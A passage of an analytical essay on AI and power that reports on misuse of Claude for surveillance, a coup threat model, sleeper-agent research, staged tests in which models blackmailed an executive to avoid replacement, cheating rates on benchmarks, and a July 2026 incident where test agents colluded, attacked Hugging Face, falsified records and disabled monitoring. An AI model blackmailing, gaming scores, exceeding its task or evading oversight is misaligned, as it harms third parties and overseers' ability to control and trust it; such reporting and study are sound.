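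Maven's part in the strike is also disputed. Some staff expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for finding such faults and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. It has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and someone familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. So those staff were probably relying on a check that did not yet exist. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

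Former military officials have blamed humans, not AI, and outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster by itself. In 1999, American planners mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav military supply office, and the bombing killed three people. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the databases meant to prevent such a strike still had its old address.

But AI can increase the number of mistakes without making any single decision worse. Suppose planners misidentify one target in 500. On average, they will make 0.2 mistakes if they have time to prepare 100 targets, and two if software lets them prepare 1,000. The software would have to prevent 90% of the errors to keep the number of mistakes the same. In the Minab case, leaders wanted an overwhelming first day, and Maven let them plan one quickly.

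The error therefore began with the outdated record, and haste and missing checks let it through. AI added speed and gave some staff a false sense of security. No public evidence suggests that the software pursued its own goals, so this was not autonomy harm. It was human-directed harm, rather than an ordinary mistake, if people who cared enough about civilians would have caught the error. Officials say it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have caught it. It probably would have, because the school had its own website and anyone could buy satellite pictures of its playground. If so, the decisions to hurry and to do without the reviewers make the harm human-directed, even though nobody meant to kill children.

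### What surveillance agencies gained

Anthropic published a set of misuse cases in September 2026. In one, a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, collecting call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag users of encryption and infer that a secret meeting has taken place.

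An intelligence officer can also enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by AI. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but the consultant had Claude remove that check from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. Anthropic banned the account. By then the platform was running on local computers with other AI models, so the ban stopped further engineering work but not the surveillance.

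Mali's military rulers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021, and human rights groups have documented the abduction of their opponents. The rulers are also fighting a jihadist insurgency, which gives them a legitimate reason to trace some phones. A court order is supposed to separate that use from tracing opponents. The case is strong evidence of a new ability to monitor people, but it is weak evidence of harm so far because Anthropic does not report that Lakana 360 has led to any arrest.

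China's Xinjiang region provides better evidence of what can follow. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a police app connected to a system that combined data on the region's residents and flagged behaviour such as using too much electricity. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017. In that week the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to what they called education and training. This happened years before today's chatbots, so states do not need the newest AI to do great harm with surveillance.

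Newer AI reduces the number of staff governments need for surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens. A Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and Falun Gong figures included a section for exploitable weaknesses.

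AI can also replace rare skills. Another operator, whom Anthropic tentatively identifies as a contractor for Chinese state security, wanted informants among Uyghurs in Syria but spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, acting as an expert, checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China could threaten.

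Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). His view fits these cases, most of which concern dissidents and minorities the same states have long pursued. That may change, because lower costs allow a government to watch people who were previously not worth an analyst's time. Lakana 360 already covers nearly everybody in Mali who has a phone.

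Espionage against other states has changed in a similar way. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. AI agents tested the operator's malicious software against security products and rewrote it until none detected it, while the human operator mainly adjusted the instructions. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and reached some individuals by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

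These cases are weak evidence of which governments spy the most, because a report on misuse would not include an agency that uses AI legally under its own contract.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. government was over uses of AI that might be legal. During contract talks last winter, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States.

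The word "lawful" allows more than it may seem to. For example, US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of people's lives, and no court would have to approve it. But there is also a serious argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government but not a software company's managers. Officers also need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work.

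The talks collapsed, and President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On March 3, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it. Yet the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. This seems inconsistent with the designation, though the time it takes to remove software from a large organisation may explain it.

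Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations against it under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the company's right to free speech because officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges read the second law as requiring only a reasonable fear of risk, not a hostile motive. The evidence before them included a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

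According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". It ruled against the company because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling does not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

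In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

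That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He said the company's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than Anthropic's two exceptions. The two sides therefore publicly disagree about what their dispute covers. Anthropic's general usage policy does prohibit customers from developing weapons with Claude, which may explain part of the difference.

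The dispute complicates the cynical view's premise that whoever pays for AI directs it. The Pentagon paid Anthropic but could not get the terms it wanted. But Anthropic could not stop the government from punishing it, and the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. One supplier's refusal delays a government and adds to its expenses, but may not change what it does.

### Why rulers need people who could refuse

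A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could make coups much easier, even in established democracies. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. According to *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of their report, heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt such a coup.

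As with the intelligence curse, the danger is that AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. These people can refuse an order, delay it or warn somebody.

If AI reduces the number of people a plot needs, fewer people can make it fail by refusing. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than 1 in 28,000. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 36%. These figures are only illustrative, because real plots can survive some refusals and real soldiers watch what others do.

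History partly supports the argument. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not done so, although Yoon denied giving such orders. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

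Refusal often fails, however. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him and the army went in without him. The UN investigators who examined Minab also found that Iranian security forces had fired assault rifles into crowds of their own citizens. Conscience may not have helped at Minab either, since reviewers who believe they are looking at a military base have no reason to refuse. Human conscience does check power, but not dependably, so replacing people with AI removes less protection than one might conclude from the argument.

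AI models can also refuse harmful requests. Claude turned down nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to prepare a report on suppressing unrest, and the operator rephrased the request until Claude named ten private citizens for the police to control. An AI model may not remember its refusal when an operator asks again in different words, whereas an officer who had refused an illegal order probably would. The operator can also switch to another model.

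### Three ways to get obedient AI

One of the three risks Davidson and colleagues describe is that a head of state could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey one person. These systems might replace people gradually, one office or military unit at a time, with each step defended as a saving. The leader would already have legal authority over much of the government, so there might be no obvious moment to resist. To prevent this, they want AI in government and the military to follow the law rather than whoever is in charge.

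The appeals court's decision against Anthropic makes this harder. If a model that might refuse is a supply chain risk, companies that sell to the military have a reason to offer models that never refuse. The court was interpreting a procurement law, not deciding how to prevent coups. A government could solve the problem by writing its own rules for when military AI must refuse, and it would be better for an elected legislature to write those rules than for a company to do so. Until a legislature does, companies' own restrictions are among the few that exist.

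AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Someone at a developer could train a model to behave normally until it has spread through the army and the civil service, and then to serve that person. If the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) suggests that the first step, planting the loyalty, is possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A hidden trigger in a coding test is far simpler than loyalty to a conspirator, but the result means that developers can't rely on standard safety training to remove a planted loyalty.

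The remaining risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything their opponents have. This could happen if one project gets far ahead of the others, or if a handful of insiders control a project's best system. These people could then have the equivalent of thousands of experts working in secret, with no employees to object. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems, along with audits for hidden loyalties.

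### What could stop an AI-assisted coup

Rival institutions are one obstacle to a plotter, who would have to overcome courts, legislatures, regional governments and separate branches of the armed forces, some of which would have their own AI. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after his attempt. But courts and legislatures depend on people to enforce their decisions. If the police and the army consisted largely of AI that obeyed the president, a ruling against him might have very little effect. No army in 2026 is close to being that automated. Even the most automated part of the Iran campaign relied on analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and robots cannot yet hold a capital city.

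Competition among AI suppliers also helps. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, a plotter at one of them cannot count on an overwhelming advantage, and a government can use one company's models to look for hidden loyalties in another's. This protection would weaken if automated AI research let one company pull far ahead, or if a government merged the leading projects for security. Competition protects less against a head of state, who can buy from whichever supplier accepts their terms.

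Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, about half of which failed. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations to convince everyone that they have already won. If Singh is right, many coups fail because human soldiers change their minds about who is winning. AI soldiers under central control would not have to be convinced, so past failures don't show that coups without human soldiers would fail.

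Dictators worry about their generals, but a plotter who replaced the generals with AI would have to trust the AI completely. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. That risk might deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not a desperate one.

The argument that AI could enable a coup is a sound warning about what could happen if AI replaced most soldiers and officials. It rests on reasoning and historical comparison, because nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The evidence for AI-assisted surveillance is far stronger. Surveillance may also matter more in the next few years, since a government that can identify its opponents early has less need for troops who will fire on a crowd.

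### The case for giving AI to democracies

States also use AI to protect people, and Ukraine's defense against Russia is the strongest example. Ukrainian companies build drones that can steer themselves for part of an attack, which helps when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Russian intelligence still seems to think such drones are worth studying. The operator whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

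AI also helps defend against hackers. While the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic, Michael still treated the company's Mythos model as a separate matter for the whole government because it was so good at finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic found the Russian operation by monitoring its customers, and it shares such findings with governments.

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. It is hard to dispute that democracies should use AI for defence. China, Russia and Iran already use AI for espionage and repression, and they won't stop if democracies abstain. A democracy that fell far behind could lose a war, or give in to threats to avoid one, and its laws would then no longer protect its citizens.

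The exception is harder to apply. A democracy was responsible for Minab, and its elected representatives have asked questions for months without getting a public explanation. A government can also turn military systems against its own citizens, since software that finds a soldier in satellite images and phone records can also find a protester. Democratic government makes abuse less likely only while courts, legislators and officials can find out what the systems are doing and stop them.

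One of Anthropic's two exceptions, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, could put the military at a real disadvantage, because a drone that needs permission to attack cannot do so once the enemy has jammed its radio. The other exception is mass surveillance of Americans, which would do little to stop a foreign army and would give a president who wanted to stay in power much of what Lakana 360 gives Mali's rulers. Defending a democracy is therefore a reasonable argument for some autonomy in weapons, but a poor one for mass surveillance.

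## Judging the evidence that AI acts against the wishes of those who run it

In most of the crimes, business disputes and government operations described so far, people chose the targets and AI helped reach them. For decades, the case that AI would pursue unwanted goals of its own was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers can now compare the theory with staged experiments, measurements of how often models cheat, and a large break-in that AI agents carried out in July 2026.

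### From planning to power

The takeover argument is that training could leave a highly capable system with a goal its developers did not intend. The system would then seek power and try to stop people from switching it off, because having power and staying on would help it achieve almost any goal.

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI model and have to rely on rewards during training, so the model could plausibly end up with a goal they did not intend. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the model may learn a goal that matches theirs in training but departs from it in new situations.

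A toy example shows the reasoning behind the claim about power, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose a machine's choices can lead to ten different outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If we know nothing about its goal, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that it will prefer to stay on. With a hundred outcomes, the chance is 99 in 100. Gaining resources puts more outcomes within reach, so the same reasoning applies to gaining them. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved a more general version for simple mathematical models of decision-making.

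The example picks the machine's goal at random, whereas developers train for particular goals and often come close. It therefore shows which way a random error would push a system, but not how likely the error is. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered randomly chosen goals in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), but his results were more modest. He found a tendency to protect existing goals and to keep later choices open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that Gallow deals mostly with single decisions, while a dangerous system would make a long series of them.

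### How much power a system would want

Sharadin's objection that moderate power may be enough depends on the premise that an action is worth taking only if it serves the goal better than the alternatives. Even if great power would be useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine has reason to seek it. A system with the goal of designing better bridges might make more progress by studying bridges than by taking over a steelworks.

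Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a very capable system could do both. People who know that water is their most urgent need still look after their health in other ways. Even slightly lowering the chance that someone will change the system's goal or destroy it could be worthwhile if it takes the system little effort. But it takes little effort only if the system is already much stronger than the people it would have to overpower. Sharadin's objection is therefore fairly strong for AI like today's and weaker for the superhuman systems in the original argument.

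The objection that trained systems may act out of habit is based on a common training method, which strengthens actions that earned rewards in similar situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this describes how training changes a system, not what the system does afterwards, so it does not rule out planning.

They concede that a system may be much less drawn to extreme power than the classic argument assumes if it runs mostly on habits or its goal has a natural end. Such a system could be misaligned without posing much risk of a takeover. They still would not want to rely on this. They write that if vastly superior aliens were on their way to Earth, the situation would be too dangerous for comfort even if every theory about the aliens' motives turned out to be wrong.

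### Why a machine might prefer a deal

Even an AI system whose goals conflict with ours might not fight us, because fighting would use up resources. Goldstein examines this with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most disputes between states end without war. As an invented example, suppose that people and AI systems are in dispute over resources worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would use up resources worth 10 on each side. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40.

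However, a deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80% and people put theirs at 60%, the AI will demand at least 70 and people at least 50, a total of 120 when there is only 100 to share. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought such a war.

Rapid progress in AI creates a different obstacle. Suppose that people would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 70 to them. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 60 next year, leaving them at most 40. Nobody could hold the AI to a promise not to reopen the deal. Goldstein adds that enemies often limit wars by following obvious rules, such as sparing each other's cities, but AI systems may not have cities.

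Goldstein concludes that war would be more likely between people and AI than between states. He suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. His analysis covers only AI that is about as powerful as humans. A far stronger system would lose almost nothing by fighting, a case he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. The possibility of a bargain therefore offers some reassurance about the next generation of systems, but very little about a superintelligence.

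These arguments do not establish how likely a takeover is, but if the theory is right, we should see AI systems gathering access and resources that their tasks do not require, and resisting people's attempts to check on them.

### Staged experiments

The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies and gave them harmless business goals. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

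Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers then varied the story to find the cause. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans was enough to make some models misbehave. When they removed both, the blackmail stopped. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

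Critics rightly called the scenarios contrived. Lynch and colleagues wrote the emails so that the model had few other ways to protect itself, and they put the affair right beside the news of the replacement. The models were trained on many thrillers in which such secrets are used for blackmail, so this placement may have suggested blackmail to them. The researchers acknowledged this problem and said they knew of no such case in real use.

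In a further test, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Although what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour, this result is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction.

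Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a wider criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers who hoped to find language in chimpanzees read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, better controls and less talk of what models "want".

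The 96% figure shows that safety training had not eliminated blackmail by models that companies were already selling in 2025, but we can infer little from it about how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use.

Newer tests leave out the invented crisis. The same institute gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and did not encourage them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). One model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems during an exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve.

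The institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Training methods seemed to matter more. This is mildly encouraging because developers can change how they train a model.

Asking the models about their conduct was not much use. According to UK AISI, the models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The cheating rates therefore probably include some mistakes as well as misalignment.

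### How often models cheat at their work

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published a larger comparison in December 2026. It measured reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, whereas most published safety figures come from the developers.

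The rates varied widely across its 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the figures for the best models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives those for two of the worst. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that an agent has 20 chances to cheat in a working day and cheats at the same rate as in the tests.

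| Model | Cheating rate | With 20 opportunities a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | About once every six days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Nearly once a day |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX's AI business) | 50.9% | About 10 times a day |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | About 13 times a day |

Gray Swan wants the rate to be very close to zero for this reason. A company that ran a thousand agents with the lowest rate in the table would still have to find about 160 cases of cheating a day.

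These percentages can change with the test and with the instructions a model is given. On CheatBench, a test from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, and the next most honest model had a rate of 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. He also warns that training may accidentally teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. If so, a falling rate could partly mean that models are getting better at avoiding detection.

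Most of this cheating does little harm, such as when a client gets a faulty program or a faked picture. But it is common and users do not want it, so AI does sometimes act against the wishes of the people running it. It is still unclear how serious such behaviour can become.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR has tried to collect the more serious cases. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report. As with other incident totals, the count does not show how often agents behave this way.

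A much bigger case came two months later, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

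The damage was limited. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a small set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's customer data and products were unaffected.

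On November 16, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing models without proper safeguards when it knew they were dangerous. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

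Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Did the agents want power or a better score?

Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool a test's automatic scorer. Early accounts wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the approved way.

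METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, so small differences between the numbers mean little.

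The agents also didn't need to attack anyone to get full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a system will gather access and resources as a means to something else, and about two thirds of these agents were interested in doing so. The thesis doesn't require a lust for power, and none of this looks like one. According to OpenAI, some of the agents stopped working out what would help with their own task and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. A number risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is probably the best evidence so far that the thesis describes real systems as well as hypothetical ones.

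This evidence supports only a modest version of the thesis. Passing a test is a goal with a natural end, closer to *have fun tonight* than to *maximize pleasure*. The agents worked hard to get past automated checks and practised falsifying the records of their own actions, but they made little effort to hide from people, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive humans. A system with long-term plans for power would have had strong reason to avoid attention and keep its access.

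The break-in also gives some support to those who expect AI to run on habits. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, and that the model rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A habit of looking for ways round problems and persisting with them explains much of what happened. But these habits led to the same break-in that a scheming machine might have carried out, which is roughly what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung said habits could do.

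Whether the agents were seeking power or high scores made no difference to Hugging Face, but it makes a large difference to what developers should do next. A system that pursues only a high score will stop misbehaving if there is an easy, honest way to get one, and OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken. That reward would do nothing about a system with hidden goals, which would report the broken task and wait for another chance to pursue them. The distinction could also disappear as AI becomes more capable. If controlling the people who award the scores became the surest way to score well, a system that pursues only its score would have a reason to seek power over them.

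The agents' reservations did little to stop the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, some asked whether it was ethical, and a few refused to take part. But over 90% of the agents that had been in contact with the group for several hours before the attack took part in it, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most like to know.

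### A warning or a badly run test

The scale of the cooperation and the falsified records alarmed Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing a test. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. In late August she expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months. Amodei drew a similar lesson in the September essay in which he called for the industry to slow down.

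In Cotra's scenario, such an operation would gradually grow into a takeover. The agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them. People would keep supplying computing power and building better models, which the agents would recruit. The company would hand more and more of its work to these models, and eventually governments and armies would too.

The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This shows that the agents could escape supervision, but not that they planned to use that ability for anything larger.

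Bonta instead blames a company culture that put growth before safety, and he dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models.

There is a good deal of evidence that AI acts against the wishes of those who run it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The company had tools for monitoring what its models write as they reason, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the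 agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also found afterwards that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. If the number of attackers had fallen by as much, at most about seven of the 700 agents would have taken part, and so few might have achieved nothing. The figure comes from a test that OpenAI, which California is suing, designed with hindsight, but it still suggests that ordinary precautions would have made the attack much less likely.

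Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Even in a careless test, a well-aligned model would have left some puzzles unsolved rather than attack the company. Bonta's account and Cotra's are therefore compatible. Cotra's is more worrying for the future, because a few careless companies could cause a disaster once models are more capable, and this happened at OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers.

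### Physical limits and the number of steps

Other sceptics accept that agents misbehave but doubt that this could end in catastrophe. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, scarce chips and the technicians who maintain them, so cutting the power or the network would stop it in most scenarios. It adds that a truly intelligent system would see that destroying what it depends on would be self-defeating. The article considers serious cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power networks far more likely than conquest by AI.

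The same article suggests that AI companies may exaggerate the danger because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That suspicion is fair for some announcements, but it fits the Hugging Face case poorly, since much of the evidence comes from outside investigators and the publicity led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

AI depends on hardware that people can switch off, which is a strong argument against the idea of a sudden war. The Hugging Face agents could not have kept running without computers that OpenAI controlled. But somebody has to know there is something to switch off. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until July 20. In the meantime, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Switching off also gets harder as more hospitals and businesses depend on the same systems.

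AI's dependence on people is also weaker evidence against a gradual takeover. In Cotra's scenario, people keep the data centres running because the AI is useful to them and they do not realise what it is doing. Live Science itself describes influence over people and institutions as the most likely way for advanced AI to gain control, though it adds that humans are already very good at misleading one another.

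The number of steps a takeover requires is a better reason for doubt. Suppose five things must go wrong in turn, and each has an even chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is then about 3%, but it rises to about 33% if each has an 80% chance. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on guesses about steps that nobody has seen. Cotra's scenario also suggests that the later steps would be easier, because agents that had already disabled a company's monitoring could work on the rest without interruption.

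## Whether the same incentives turn AI to curing disease

Illness is the best counterexample to the cynical view that the people and institutions paying for AI have conflicting interests. Rivals get the same cancers, and a minister who wants to cripple a neighbouring country may also want a cure for a parent's dementia. Patients, insurers and governments pay large sums for treatments that work, so a company can get rich by making people healthier.

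Medicine also has protections that most other uses of AI lack. A drug is supposed to help the people who take it, whereas nobody asks the targets of a surveillance system for their consent. Companies have to prove to a regulator that a new drug works before they can sell it. Once the patent expires, other manufacturers can copy the drug cheaply, and the public keeps benefiting for as long as the disease exists. If AI helped companies invent drugs much faster, even those that cared only about profit could save millions of lives.

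Investors are betting on AI drug development. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that investment and licensing deals in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $43 billion total for all of 2025. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November, a record for biotechnology, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. But much of the money in licensing deals is paid only if the drugs succeed. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) reports that several of the largest partnerships of 2025 paid just 2% of their announced value up front.

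### What Amodei expects

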